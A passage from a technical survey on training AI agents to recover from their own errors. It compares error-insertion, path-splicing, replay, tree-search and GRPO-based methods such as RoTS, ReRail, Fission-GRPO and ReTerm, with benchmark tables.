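The main objection to insertion is that it tends to produce simple errors that show up immediately, whereas many serious errors are mistaken plans that show up late. The methods above give this objection some support. In the examples from GUI-Reflection, the agent starts correcting its error on the next step. Most of PALADIN's failures come with an error code. In TermiGen, a second model rejects an inserted mistake unless it is likely to trigger informative feedback.

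This kind of practice may strengthen what agents already do best. Agents in Kraishan's tests caught most explicit tool errors, and few of the failed desktop runs that Hu and colleagues traced began with a visible slip. Zhu and colleagues examined 50 runs without inserted errors and found that about half of the mistakes were missing checks. An agent that skips its final check gets no error message, so the rule about informative feedback tends to leave out the most common natural mistake.

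Planning errors also remain difficult after a different kind of recovery training. Xie and colleagues sorted their trained terminal agent's errors into five types. The agent recovered from at most 32% of the errors in each of four types: planning, implementation, verification, and time and resource management. Its recovery rate was higher for the fifth type, misused commands.

Developers can also use this procedure for errors that aren't visible. For example, they could insert a false assumption, let the run continue for twenty steps, and only then ask for a recovery. This takes more work, because the teacher has to find the cause or receive a hint, and someone has to confirm that the assumption made the run go wrong.

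The best argument for inserting errors is that it can cover rare faults. An agent may need to handle a fault that occurs once in ten thousand runs, and training data that matched natural frequencies would hardly include it. *DataTrace* (2026) compared inserted faults in data-processing systems with ten real incidents. The real faults were almost all logic errors that produced no error message, while the inserted ones covered a wider range, including structural damage. The two sets had no family of faults in common, yet three models ranked in the same order on both when asked to find the cause. Inserted faults may therefore be good enough for comparing models even when they are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong, though ten incidents and three models are too few to settle this.

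Developers can make inserted errors more realistic by copying recorded failures. Dong and colleagues draw their tool faults from logs of real errors, then balance the types so that rare ones appear often enough to learn from. *CORRECT* (2025) matches each successful run with the most similar human-annotated failure and has GPT-5 adapt that failure to the new run. *Aegis* (2025) found that its inserted failures differed from collections of real failures about as much as two real collections differed from each other. But that comparison measured similarity of meaning in the text, so it could miss differences in how soon an error surfaces.

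Logs are most useful for finding faults outside the agent, such as failed service calls, which leave error messages that a program can count. The commands in a bad plan often all run without error, so annotators still have to find these plans, which removes much of the cost advantage.

The position of an inserted error matters as well as its type. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* reports that decisive errors in a set of real failures tended to come early. The researchers had inserted their own errors at steps chosen uniformly at random, so they had to resample their data to imitate the natural pattern.

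A harder problem is that an error can be realistic and still be poor practice for the particular model being trained. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested this on three small models with four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of the training solutions, followed each with an admission of the mistake and the right step, and masked the wrong steps. For multiplication, they checked that their error-inserting program, given 10,000 tries, could exactly reproduce at least 95% of each model's own errors.

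The models learned to correct the inserted errors but often missed natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognised 83% of the inserted errors and 20% of those made by a version of itself trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the inserted errors and 8% of the natural ones. Accuracy hardly improved on multiplication, but two of the three models gained about ten points on Sudoku.

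Wu and colleagues conclude that the context of an error matters as much as its form. A program can insert the same wrong digit that a model might write, but in a place where the model would never write it. A model trained on such errors may learn to react to steps that look out of place, which its own errors do not.

The result may not apply fully to agents, because these models had only their own text to go on, while an agent sees what its action did. An error message gives the agent reason to doubt a command that looked right when it wrote it. But when an action fails silently, the agent is in much the same position as the models doing multiplication.

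## Recovery data made from the agent's own errors

Errors from agents' ordinary runs are more realistic than inserted errors, which often occur where agents wouldn't go wrong. The simplest way to use them is to train on successful runs that contain setbacks. *AREX-2* (2026) keeps a run if its best submission scores high enough, even if the run contains failed attempts and abandoned approaches. It leaves steps that made no progress out of the training loss.

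Filtering an agent's runs for recoveries yields little data when the agent rarely recovers. In the desktop tests by Hu and colleagues, for example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered from only 2 of 571 error states. Other methods build recoveries from failed runs. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes an early method, STaR, which gave a model the correct answer to a problem it had failed and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. *Re-ReST* (2024) applied a related idea to agents, adding the outputs of a second model, the reflector, to the agent's self-generated data.

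### Joining a bad run to a good one

*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the agent's failed attempts in the training examples. The agent explores each task by Monte Carlo tree search, which is used only to collect training data and not by the trained agent. It tries different actions from the same point, and the search passes the resulting rewards back up the tree to guide later choices. The resulting tree contains good and bad runs that share a beginning.

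The same model then reads each bad run to find the first error. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), the model labels each action as good, bad or uncertain. A program cuts the bad run at the first error, inserts a thought announcing a change of course, and attaches the rest of a good run that branched from the same parent node. *agent r*, a commentary on the project's code, calls this "path surgery". The survey's formula ends the bad part one step before the error, but that would leave no error in the example to correct.

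The cut comes at the first error the model can already recognise, which may be later than the root-cause step, so that the model is able to learn from the correction. After training, the model may recognise errors sooner, so Yuan and colleagues repeat the cycle with the improved model. They report that the model kept getting better at recovering over the rounds and got stuck in fewer loops. Across an online shop, simulated science experiments and a crafting game, the method outperformed the baselines by 5.59%. That figure measures task performance, so the gain could come from better recovery, fewer mistakes or both.

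The method's weakness is that it edits the text of a run without changing the environment to match. Suppose a bad run of the archive task packs an empty folder and then deletes the log, and the model labels only the deletion as a mistake. Suppose also that the good run branched off before the agent read the log. The joined record then shows the agent deleting the log, writing that it made a mistake, and reading addresses from the deleted log, which would fail on a real machine.

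The good continuation comes from a run in which the error never happened, so it doesn't show how to repair the error. A student model trained on it can learn to abandon a bad plan, which is enough after a fruitless search or a visit to the wrong page, but it can't learn to find a misplaced file or remove a duplicate payment. It may even learn to carry on as if admitting a mistake had undone the damage.

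The problem doesn't arise in pure reasoning tasks, where the text is the whole state. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) cut a model's failed mathematics solutions in half, had the model continue each one five times, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. They trained only on the continuations. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2025 competition problems rose from 30.0% to 37.5%. Training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions gave 34.7%, so the recoveries account for about 3 of the 7.5 points. The method doesn't check where the reasoning went wrong, so some of the half-solutions may not contain an error.

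### Restoring the state by replay

An agent can practise repairing its own error only if the environment contains the damage that error caused. The usual way to recreate the damage is to replay the recorded actions, as in takeover tests. Replay needs no calls to the model, so returning to step 40 of a run takes some machine time but doesn't require repeating the reasoning that produced the first 39 actions.

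Replay requires tasks that can be repeated from the same starting point. Bu and colleagues had to set up accounts for mail and video services in advance. On a live website, other people change the data between attempts, and a sent email can't be recalled. Training by replay is therefore done mostly in simulated services and on disposable machines.

Two alternatives avoid replay. *WebSynthesis* (2025) runs its tree search inside a learned model of the web, which predicts what each page would show. It extracts rollback runs from the tree and trains on about 4,000 runs, including direct ones. But *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) warns that such models' errors compound over long runs. Its method has the language model make a single new decision at a recorded point, guided by a record of past experience. This avoids having to restore or predict the environment, but it doesn't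 show whether the new decision would have worked.

### Going back to the step before the mistake

*Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to let the agent retry its own decisions. An earlier version of the paper called the method LEAFE. At regular intervals, or after a failure, the agent reviews its run, names the step *k* where it went wrong, and writes a short note *z* with a diagnosis and a suggestion. The program then resets the environment, replays the actions before step *k*, and lets the agent choose again with the note in its context. The new run can also fail and lead to another review, so the attempts form a tree.

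Training then removes the note, as in hint stripping, except that the model has written its own hint. If *a*′ₖ is the new action, the student minimises

−log π(*a*′ₖ | *u*, *o*ₖ, *h*ₖ₋₁) + β · *L*(successful runs)

The second term is ordinary imitation of the agent's successful runs, which keeps it from losing existing skills, and β sets its weight.

The history *h*ₖ₋₁ stops before the mistake. In the archive task, the agent might trace the empty archive back to the relative path and note that it should use the full one. The student would then learn to write the full path when it is in `/tmp`, from an example that doesn't include the empty archive. This teaches the student to avoid the error, but teaches recovery only where the history already contains an earlier mistake. A second version of the method also trains the model to write the reviews that led to success, which gives it some practice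 in diagnosis.

Ge and colleagues report pass@1, the share of single runs that succeed, and pass@128, the share of tasks the model solves at least once in 128 independent runs. The table compares these percentages for their method and the GRPO-trained model it started from. The first four rows use Qwen2.5-7B, and the last uses Qwen2.5-72B. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and CodeContests consists of programming problems.

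| Task set | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, new method | Pass@128, GRPO | Pass@128, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 67.5 | 66.5 | 85.4 | 89.2 |
| ALFWorld | 69.5 | 67.5 | 91.4 | 94.3 |
| SciWorld | 27.2 | 27.9 | 57.3 | 62.0 |
| Sokoban | 58.2 | 64.6 | 68.0 | 78.4 |
| CodeContests | 20.5 | 17.1 | 37.0 | 47.9 |

Pass@128 rose on all five sets, while Pass@1 fell on three. A task that the model solves in only 1% of runs still has a 72% chance of counting as solved under Pass@128, so this measure mostly shows whether the model can ever solve the task. The method widened the range of tasks the agent can solve but did not generally make it more dependable in a single run, which is what most users get. Sokoban is the clear exception, perhaps because a wrong push can trap a box permanently, so avoiding mistakes matters more there than repairing them.

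Some of the gain comes from the extra imitation training. On SciWorld, training the GRPO model further on only its successful runs raised Pass@128 from 57.3% to 59.3%, and adding the revised actions raised it to 62.0%. Ge and colleagues also found that leaving the notes in the training examples lowered Pass@128 on Sokoban from 78.4% to 72.0%.

In single runs, alternating the second version with further GRPO training gave better results than the longer GRPO training alone. Pass@1 was 78.7% versus 70.7% on Sokoban, and 74.3% versus 71.2% on WebShop. The reviews seem to add new decisions for reinforcement learning to select from once the agent's own attempts have become too similar.

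### RoTS: a tree of errors and repairs

Bu and colleagues start many of their recoveries after an error has already done damage. Their method, RoTS (robustness-driven trajectory synthesis), builds a tree of desktop runs for each task, with screenshots as nodes and actions as edges. Four ordinary attempts from the same snapshot form the first branches, and a language-model judge marks each as a success or a failure. The program then adds branches for 32 rounds, each time looking for a new error along a successful run and for a repair in a failed one.

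To find new errors, it looks for fragile points, where the agent succeeded but could easily have gone wrong. At each node of a successful run, the agent proposes several next actions, and a critic model decides which would make progress. If *g* is the share that it accepts, the node's fragility score is

*f* = (1 − *g*) + *c* · √[ln(*V*ₚ + 1) / (*V* + 1)]

*V* is the number of times the program has branched from this node, *V*ₚ is the same count for the node before it, and *c* is 0.25. The first term favours nodes where the agent often proposes a wrong action, and the second favours nodes the program has rarely branched from.

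Suppose that in the archive task the agent is about to write its list. It proposes four commands, and three use the relative path, so *g* = 0.25. The program has branched from this node once and from the previous one three times. The score is

*f* = 0.75 + 0.25 · √(ln 4 / 2) = 0.75 + 0.21 = 0.96

A neighbouring node with *g* = 0.5 that the program has never tried scores 0.50 + 0.29 = 0.79, if the count for the node before it is also three. The program therefore returns to the first node by replaying the actions that lead there, then lets the agent continue. The agent will probably misplace the file, and the tree gains a failed run that shares its beginning with a successful one.

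These shared beginnings help locate the error. For every run, the judge records the milestones the task requires, what changed on the screen at each step, and why the run succeeded or failed. When a run fails, a reflector model reads these notes for the branches that split off from it. It then proposes steps at which the run was in an error state, and gives each a priority and advice on how to recover. The program selects one by its priority plus the same bonus for rarely tried nodes and replays the run to that point. A recovery model then continues the run using the advice.

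In one run, the agent had finished changing a computer's language settings but then removed English from the list. Two steps later, the reflector advised it to restore English, because the goal didn't require removing it. The recovery model put English back and completed the task. Agent-R's splice could not have produced this example, since restoring English makes sense only on a machine where English is missing.

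On Bu and colleagues' recovery benchmark, the original model acknowledged the error in 60.4% of attempts. The reflector did so in 62.6% without the notes from neighbouring branches and 67.1% with them. Recovery rose from 42.9% for the original model to 44.3% for the method without advice and 46.1% with it. These gains are modest, but they add many usable recoveries over a large number of attempts.

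### What RoTS collected and what it achieved

Bu and colleagues applied the method to 20,000 tasks with three agents, producing 68 runs per task for each agent. They trained on single steps instead of whole runs. They used two critic models to remove incorrect steps, but kept correct steps from failed runs. A language model used the critics' comments to rewrite the agents' reasoning in a common format. The training examples did not include the recovery advice. The final dataset had 800,000 steps, 80,000 of which contained a reflection on an error.

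To test their way of exploring the tree, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100,000 steps from each of four versions. All four had a similar budget for runs and the same 10% share of reflections, so they differed mainly in which errors and repairs the data contained. The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the share of OSWorld tasks the agent completed in all four runs.

| How the runs were collected | Acknowledged the error | Recovered | OSWorld success | Success in all four runs |
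|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts only | 19.9 | 12.1 | 18.1 | 8.6 |
| With branches from fragile points | 22.5 | 14.4 | 19.6 | 9.1 |
| With repairs of failed runs | 28.3 | 18.1 | 19.5 | 12.1 |
| With both | 32.1 | 22.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

Repairs contributed most of the gain in recovery. Branches from fragile points added little on their own but more when combined with repairs, perhaps because they supply new errors to repair. Recovery rose by 10 points and ordinary success by only 3.3, so the method mainly improved recovery, as intended.

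The models trained on the full dataset did well on OSWorld with a limit of 50 steps:

| Agent | Success | Success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 34.1 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 41.0 | 21.1 |
| RoTS-7B | 36.3 | 26.3 |
| RoTS-32B | 47.4 | 33.8 |

Measuring success in all four runs is nearly the opposite of Pass@128, since a single failure fails the task. RoTS-32B kept 71% of its average success under this stricter measure, compared with 45% for OpenCUA-32B. Bu and colleagues take this as a sign of better recovery, because an agent that can correct occasional errors should succeed more consistently. The evidence is indirect, because an agent that varies its actions less between runs also scores higher. Each agent ran at the sampling temperature its developers reported, or at zero if they reported none, so the amount of variation may have differed between agents for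 reasons unrelated to recovery.

In the recovery tests, RoTS-32B completed 49.7% of tasks when it took over immediately after the error and 33.2% when it took over five steps later, compared with 45.5% and 25.9% for OpenCUA-32B. At the longest delay, RoTS-32B nearly matched Qwen3-VL-Plus, the model that supplied the recoveries it was trained on. It remained weak at errors that involve stopping, recovering in only 17.4% of cases where an agent had failed to recognise that it was finished.

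### ReRail: chained tasks with known values

RoTS relies on language models to decide whether a run succeeded and where it failed. Hu and colleagues built ReRail to make both decisions with programs instead. It uses tasks long enough for an error to spread from one application to another.

They converted tasks from OSWorld into graphs of executable operations. Running a graph on a clean machine records the correct value at every step. They then linked tasks by replacing a value given in one instruction with a result from another task. For example, one task might ask for the total of a spreadsheet column and another for a given number to go into a letter. In the linked version, the agent has to put the spreadsheet total in the letter, and a wrong total produces a wrong letter without any warning.

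A check that only compares the letter with the agent's own total would accept this error, so Hu and colleagues tied the checks to the recorded correct values. They also tested the checks by corrupting values, such as by shifting a date or leaving out a fee, and kept a chain of tasks only if its checks caught at least half of the corruptions. This left 477 chains. The threshold is fairly low, so some recoveries may have passed the final check with an error still in place.

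The six models from the takeover tests attempted the chained tasks. For each failed run, a program compared the run with the correct values to find the root-cause step, and it dropped cases where its confidence was below 0.7. It then prepared error states from 0 to 25 steps after the root cause, as in the takeover tests.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the future student, then tried to recover with increasingly detailed hints:

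- The first hint identified the faulty step, and the model had eight attempts.
- If all of them failed, the second hint added the observation that conflicted with that step, and the model had eight more.
- The third hint also named the affected records, again for eight attempts.
- If the model still failed, a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Terra, had one attempt with the third hint.

The program kept the first recovery that passed the final check, then removed the hints and any reasoning that repeated them.

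This produced 8,577 recoveries, 78.4% of them from the student itself and the rest from the stronger model. The student's share is high even though it had recovered from only 2.8% of error states in the tests when told where the error was. At 2.8% per attempt, at least one of 24 independent attempts would succeed about half the time. The hints here were also more detailed, and the program discarded cases that neither model solved. The dataset therefore leans towards errors that the student could already repair with enough help.

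### What ReRail changed

Training raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's recovery rate on its own failures from 0.35% to 10.33%, and the share of errors it detected from 19.8% to 31.9%. The training and test tasks came from different benchmarks. The gain depended heavily on how late the agent took over.

| Steps after the root cause | Error states | Recovered before training | Recovered after training |
|---|---|---|---|
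| 0 | 167 | 2 | 27 |
| 5 | 126 | 0 | 18 |
| 10 | 103 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | 80 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 37 | 0 | 0 |

The most interesting recoveries are at depths 5 to 15, where the model had made none before. In one case, a user asked for their usual salad. Kimi-K3 went straight to the restaurant's menu and made up a plausible meal. The trained model took over right after that first mistake, opened the past orders, read the receipts, found a salad that appeared in half of them, and completed the order.

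Hu and colleagues again attribute the zeros at depths 20 and 25 to the 20-screenshot limit. The 58 states at depth 20 are too few to confirm this, since recovery was already falling and even a true rate of 2.5% would produce no recoveries about a quarter of the time. But the trained model also took over failures by Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B. Across all three sets, it recovered from 11 of 194 states at depth 15 and none of 151 at depth 20. Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B had recovered from 3 of their own 93 states at depth 20. The trained model's drop to zero therefore looks real, although either lost screenshots or more accumulated damage could explain it.

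The trained model also became better at tasks from a normal start. Its success rate rose from 9.2% to 24.5% on the benchmark that supplied the error states, and from 24.1% to 34.9% on a set of long web tasks. Better general skill could explain some of the gain in recovery, since an agent has to finish the task after correcting the error, but probably not all of it. A version trained on clean runs improved at tasks from a normal start but not at recovery.

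Hu and colleagues also trained a variant with the hints left in the training examples. Its recovery rate was 7.4%, and its success rate from a normal start was 11.1%. It noticed 17.0% of errors, fewer than before training, presumably because it had learned to rely on the hints to point them out. Ge and colleagues also found that performance fell when they kept the notes.

The other variant used chained tasks without the recorded values or the corruption tests. It recovered from more errors than the full method (13.0% versus 10.3%), but it noticed fewer and succeeded in only 17.2% of tasks from a normal start. Hu and colleagues explain that it had learned to redo earlier work indiscriminately. Every case in a takeover test contains an error, so this habit helps there but harms runs without errors. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without the same agent's results from a normal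 start.

### Errors, judges and costs

| Method | Whose errors | State when the new actions begin | What judges success | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The student's | Not restored at the join | The environment's reward | None |
| Ge and colleagues | The student's | Just before the mistake | The environment or a test program | None |
| Bu and colleagues | Three other agents' | Often after the mistake | A language model | Qwen3-VL-Plus |
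| Hu and colleagues | Six models', including the student's | 0 to 25 steps after the mistake | A program with known correct values | GPT-5.6-Terra, for about a fifth of recoveries |

The two desktop methods train on real mistakes, but mostly those of other models. Wu, Kapur and colleagues' experiments with arithmetic suggest that a student learns best from errors in places where it would make them itself. If so, training on other models' mistakes loses part of the advantage that real errors have over inserted ones. The source of the errors may matter less for agents. In the phone tests by Lim and colleagues, most models were no better at recovering from their own errors than other models were. None of the four projects compared a student trained on its own errors with one trained on other models' errors, keeping everything else equal.

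The choice of judge affects how much wrong data enters the training set. Bu and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 90% of 500 runs, but most of those runs were failures, which makes agreement easier. Its reported F1 score of about 77%, which reflects both missed and false successes, implies roughly 85 correctly identified successes and 50 wrong verdicts. Checking individual steps limits the harm, since a wrong verdict on a run doesn't automatically add its bad steps to the training data. Hu and colleagues' program avoids most such judgements but works only for tasks where a program can compute every intermediate value, which rules out many ordinary requests, such as improving the wording of a letter.

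RoTS cost about $48,100 in computing and model calls over 16 days, or $2.40 per task, with roughly 200 runs per task. This figure excludes training and the work of the annotators, who prepared files and starting states for the tasks. Hu and colleagues spent about $20,000 on model calls for their benchmark and training data combined, and used up to 256 graphics processors. Fine-tuning took 18 hours on 64 of these processors, so most of the effort in this kind of training goes into producing and checking recoveries.

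## Reinforcement learning for recovery

A recovery dataset contains mistakes made by one version of a model. Suppose the agent in the archive task trains on a thousand recoveries from misplaced files. It soon stops misplacing files and starts to fail in other ways, such as packing a list with half of the addresses missing, but the dataset still contains only recoveries from misplaced files. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* that collections of errors become outdated in this way as the agent improves. Xie and colleagues give the same reason for not relying on their own recovery dataset alone.

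In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks throughout training, so its failures always come from a recent version of itself. Several methods from 2026 save these failures and have the agent practise from them.

### How GRPO weighs attempts to recover

Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning. Its group average replaces the second network that older methods such as PPO train to estimate how much reward to expect. For recovery, the task is to finish from a saved error state. The agent makes *G* attempts from that state, the verifier gives attempt *i* a reward *R*ᵢ, and the attempt's group-relative advantage is

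*Â*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)) / (std(*R*) + δ)

where δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With 4 successes in 16 attempts, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it in one with a negative advantage. For each token, it maximises

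min( ρ*Â*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *Â* )

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated agent divided by its probability under the agent that made the attempt. Once ρ has moved past the limit in the direction that the advantage favours, the token stops contributing, which keeps a single update from changing the agent too much.

The rarer a success is within its group, the more it counts:

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
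|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

A weak agent may fail every attempt in most groups and so learn nothing from them. In desktop tests by Hu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered from 0.35% of error states before recovery training and 10.3% after fine-tuning on recoveries. If all states are equally hard, a group of 16 attempts has about a 5% chance of containing a success at the first rate and about an 82% chance at the second. This is a good reason to fine-tune on demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning.

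*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues) adds an objective that trains the agent to predict the terminal's responses. Failed runs contain plenty of information about how a terminal responds, so the agent can learn from them too.

Starting from a saved error also makes credit assignment more precise. The mistake is only part of the context, so it no longer gets the same weight in training as the repair, and all 16 attempts start from the same error.

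### What ordinary training already improves

An agent gets some practice at recovery even without training designed for it, because some of its runs go wrong and still earn the reward. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent learns this way from ordinary GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B on tasks where they could score individual actions: FrozenLake (a grid-crossing puzzle) and DeepCoder-MT (multi-turn programming problems). They then put the original and the trained model in the same states and sampled 16 actions from each.

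The trained model chose better actions in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake states and 46.8% of the programming states. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the model's turn, these figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. The trained model also completed more tasks from identical error states (51.3% against 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% on the programming problems).

A reward given at the end of a run is the same whether the agent made no errors or made some and recovered, as long as enough turns remain for the recovery. An agent can therefore get more reward by becoming better at fixing errors, even if its individual steps get slightly worse. This seems to have happened on the programming problems, where the average quality of single steps fell during training while total reward rose. GRPO raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts from 48.3%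 to 59.0% when the agent had all ten turns, but lowered it from 34.0% to 29.2% when the agent had a quarter of them.

This habit is dangerous when a wrong step can't be undone. Zhu, Jin and colleagues reduced it by sampling a turn limit for each training task, from 10% to 100% of the maximum, and telling the agent how many turns remained. After this training, the agent solved 38.1% of the programming problems with a quarter of the maximum turns and 61.2% with all of them.

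### Fission-GRPO: several attempts from one failed call

In ordinary GRPO, the agent usually gets one attempt to recover from any particular error, but Zhang and colleagues give it several. When an agent in training makes a malformed tool call, or one that doesn't match the reference call, their program appends an error message and has the agent try again several times from that point. These attempts form their own GRPO group. The program keeps failures in a buffer and uses the newest first.

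A fixed program writes the error message for a malformed call. If the call is well-formed but wrong, a second model sees the correct call and writes what a tool might plausibly return. Zhang and colleagues instructed this model not to give away the answer, and human annotators judged 96 of 100 sampled messages acceptable in that respect. But their example of an acceptable message, "parameter status expects value OPEN", includes the correct value.

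Qwen3-8B scored higher on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, when trained with Fission-GRPO than with ordinary GRPO. After 432 updates of equal cost, ordinary GRPO reached 41.75% and Fission-GRPO reached 46.75%. After 312 updates, the figures were 43.75% and 46.12%, so extra computing doesn't explain the gain. The share of runs that succeeded after an error rose by 5.7 points on average, and the share that succeeded without any error rose by 1.75 points.

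Much of this gain comes from the content of the error messages. Accuracy was 42.75% for the main GRPO baseline, 44.0% with one generic message for every error, and 46.75% with the specific messages. Practice from failed calls therefore added 1.25 points, and the specific messages added another 2.75.

The agent's improvement is visible in its logs. In a file-management task, the original model repeated an invalid command until the conversation broke down. The GRPO version recognised the error but passed the listing tool an unsupported argument. The Fission-GRPO version searched for the missing file before trying again.

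The method's weak point is that the second model writes an error message for each of these wrong calls, while a real service would accept many of them without returning an error. This turns silent errors into visible ones, which agents already handle best.

### ReTerm: recovery from whole failed runs

ReTerm, released by Xie and colleagues in October 2026, uses real machines, where an error produces a message only if the software reports it. It first fine-tunes the agent on a teacher's recoveries, then uses reinforcement learning to train it from its own failures.

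To collect the recoveries, they had Qwen3.5-9B attempt terminal tasks several times, each time in a container inside a virtual machine. At the end of each attempt, their program paused the machine and saved a snapshot before running the verifier, so the snapshot would not include the verifier's changes. If the attempt failed, they restored the snapshot and let a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continue.

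The teacher received the instruction and the student's history. It was told that the attempt had failed, but not which tests it had failed. It was prompted to inspect what the attempt had left behind, work out again what the task required, diagnose the failure, and then decide what to keep, repair, isolate or discard. It also had to write a new test from the instruction instead of reusing the student's tests, which may contain the same misunderstanding as the student's work.

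Four filters removed poor recoveries:

- The final state had to pass the verifier.
- Messages and tool calls had to be well formed.
- The teacher could not break an explicit rule of the task.
- It could not keep repeating a failed action without a meaningful change.

Programs applied the first two filters. For the other two, simple rules flagged suspicious cases and a language model reviewed them. About 10,000 recoveries passed and became the dataset ReTerm-10K.

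Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the student on 6,000 of these examples, computing the loss only on the teacher's continuation. They removed the detailed guidance, as in hint stripping, but kept a short notice that the previous attempt had failed and that nobody had reset the environment.

They kept the other 4,000 tasks for reinforcement learning. Each update uses eight groups of ordinary attempts and two groups of recovery attempts, with 16 attempts in every group. Whenever an ordinary group contains a failure, the program picks one failed run and puts its history and machine state in a queue. The recovery groups draw the newest entries first, and the oldest drop out when the queue is full. The queue provides enough recovery tasks even when the latest batch has few failures, but some entries come from a slightly older version of the agent.

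Every recovery begins where a failed run ended, so the agent has to work with both the damage and any useful work left behind. In one test case, the task was to set up a code repository that publishes each branch to its own web page. The original model kept deleting its repository and starting again. When Xie and colleagues let a GRPO-trained model continue, it deleted and rebuilt the repository several more times, until its scripts pointed to folders that no longer existed. The ReTerm model first checked the existing setup and found that the publishing script sent every update to both pages and that neither the login server nor the web server was running. It then revised the setup without deleting the repository.

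### How much ReTerm gained

The main test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks according to CAMEL-AI's *SETA*, so each task is worth about 1.1 points.

| Version | Success (%) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.2 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned on recoveries | 25.8 | 23 |
| Standard GRPO | 28.0 | 25 |
| ReTerm | 34.8 | 31 |

ReTerm leads standard GRPO by six tasks. That is about one standard error if the two sets of results are independent, so this comparison alone doesn't show that recovery groups beat ordinary ones.

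Xie and colleagues also don't state whether the GRPO baseline starts from the fine-tuned model, as ReTerm's reinforcement learning does. Their description of it as standard GRPO "instead of" their version suggests that it does. If it started from the original model, part of ReTerm's 6.8-point lead came from the fine-tuning. They don't give the baseline's computing budget either. ReTerm makes 160 attempts per update, 32 of them recoveries, so a baseline with only the eight ordinary groups would have made 20% fewer attempts. Fission-GRPO's comparison is more convincing on this point because it equalised the updates.

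The gain over the original model is on firmer ground. It held in four harnesses, the programs that pass commands and output between a model and a machine:

| Harness | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | ReTerm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 20.2 | 34.8 |
| Terminus-2 | 22.5 | 32.6 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 19.1 | 25.8 |
| OpenHands | 15.7 | 28.1 |

The model resolved 58.4% of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 45.2%. Its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, which involve no environment to repair, also rose from 73.3% to 93.3%, so much of what it learned is more general than recovery.

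A language model and then human reviewers also judged whether agents recovered from errors in their Terminal-Bench runs. ReTerm had a higher recovery rate than standard GRPO for all five types of error, but its rate was at most 32% for every type except misused commands.

The recovery prompt may partly explain this. It begins "Your previous attempt failed," which gives the agent the same information as the warning in the desktop takeover tests. The agent therefore practises finding and repairing an error without having to work out that there is one. A user's first request includes no such notice, but the recovery rates above come from first attempts, so some of the practice carries over. To train noticing as well, developers could remove the notice and mix in runs that had ended correctly, so the agent would have to decide whether anything needed repair.

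### ReflectPO: choosing where to review a run

A failed run may have gone wrong long before it ended, so its last state may be a poor place to start a repair. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) compares the agent's runs to look for earlier points to start from.

They first measured how often Qwen3-8B recovered without help on BFCL and on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. A judge model marked 84% of runs as containing an error. The agent later corrected 19% of the wrong steps, but it corrected every error in only 14% of those runs, and in only 3% of those on τ²-bench. Complete recovery is the more useful measure, because in *When to Intervene?* agents that fixed only some of their errors finished no more tasks than agents that fixed none.

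During training, the agent makes eight runs of each task, and a program merges them into a tree. Two runs share a node for as long as their actions and results are identical, apart from details such as timestamps. Where runs diverge at a node *v*, the program groups them by what they did over the next five steps and computes

*D*(*v*) = Var( *r̄*₁, *r̄*₂, … )

where *r̄*₁, *r̄*₂ and so on are the average final rewards of the groups. If the runs split into groups that average 0.9 and 0.3, *D* is 0.09. If they average 0.6 and 0.5, it is 0.0025. The program therefore reviews the first split, where the choice seems to have mattered.

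The program takes the run with the lowest reward at that point and another run that chose differently and scored at least as well. A guide model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compares the two and writes a hint for the weaker run. The program then restores the weaker run's environment to the latest saved state in the compared stretch, adds the hint to the last tool result, and lets the agent continue.

In one task, the agent had to moderate product reviews. It deleted the one review that needed deleting, then reported that everything was done, and received a reward of 0.75. The hint was that another review still needed a decision. With this hint, the agent scored 0.92 on a new run.

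The program also checks for loops, where the agent's last two actions and their results exactly repeat an earlier pair. In one such run, the agent kept searching a pharmacy's catalogue for dosages written as "850mg tablet" and "10mg tablet" and found nothing. The hint was to check how the catalogue stores dosages, and a search for "10mg" then worked. The reward rose only from 0.36 to 0.39 because most of the task was still unfinished.

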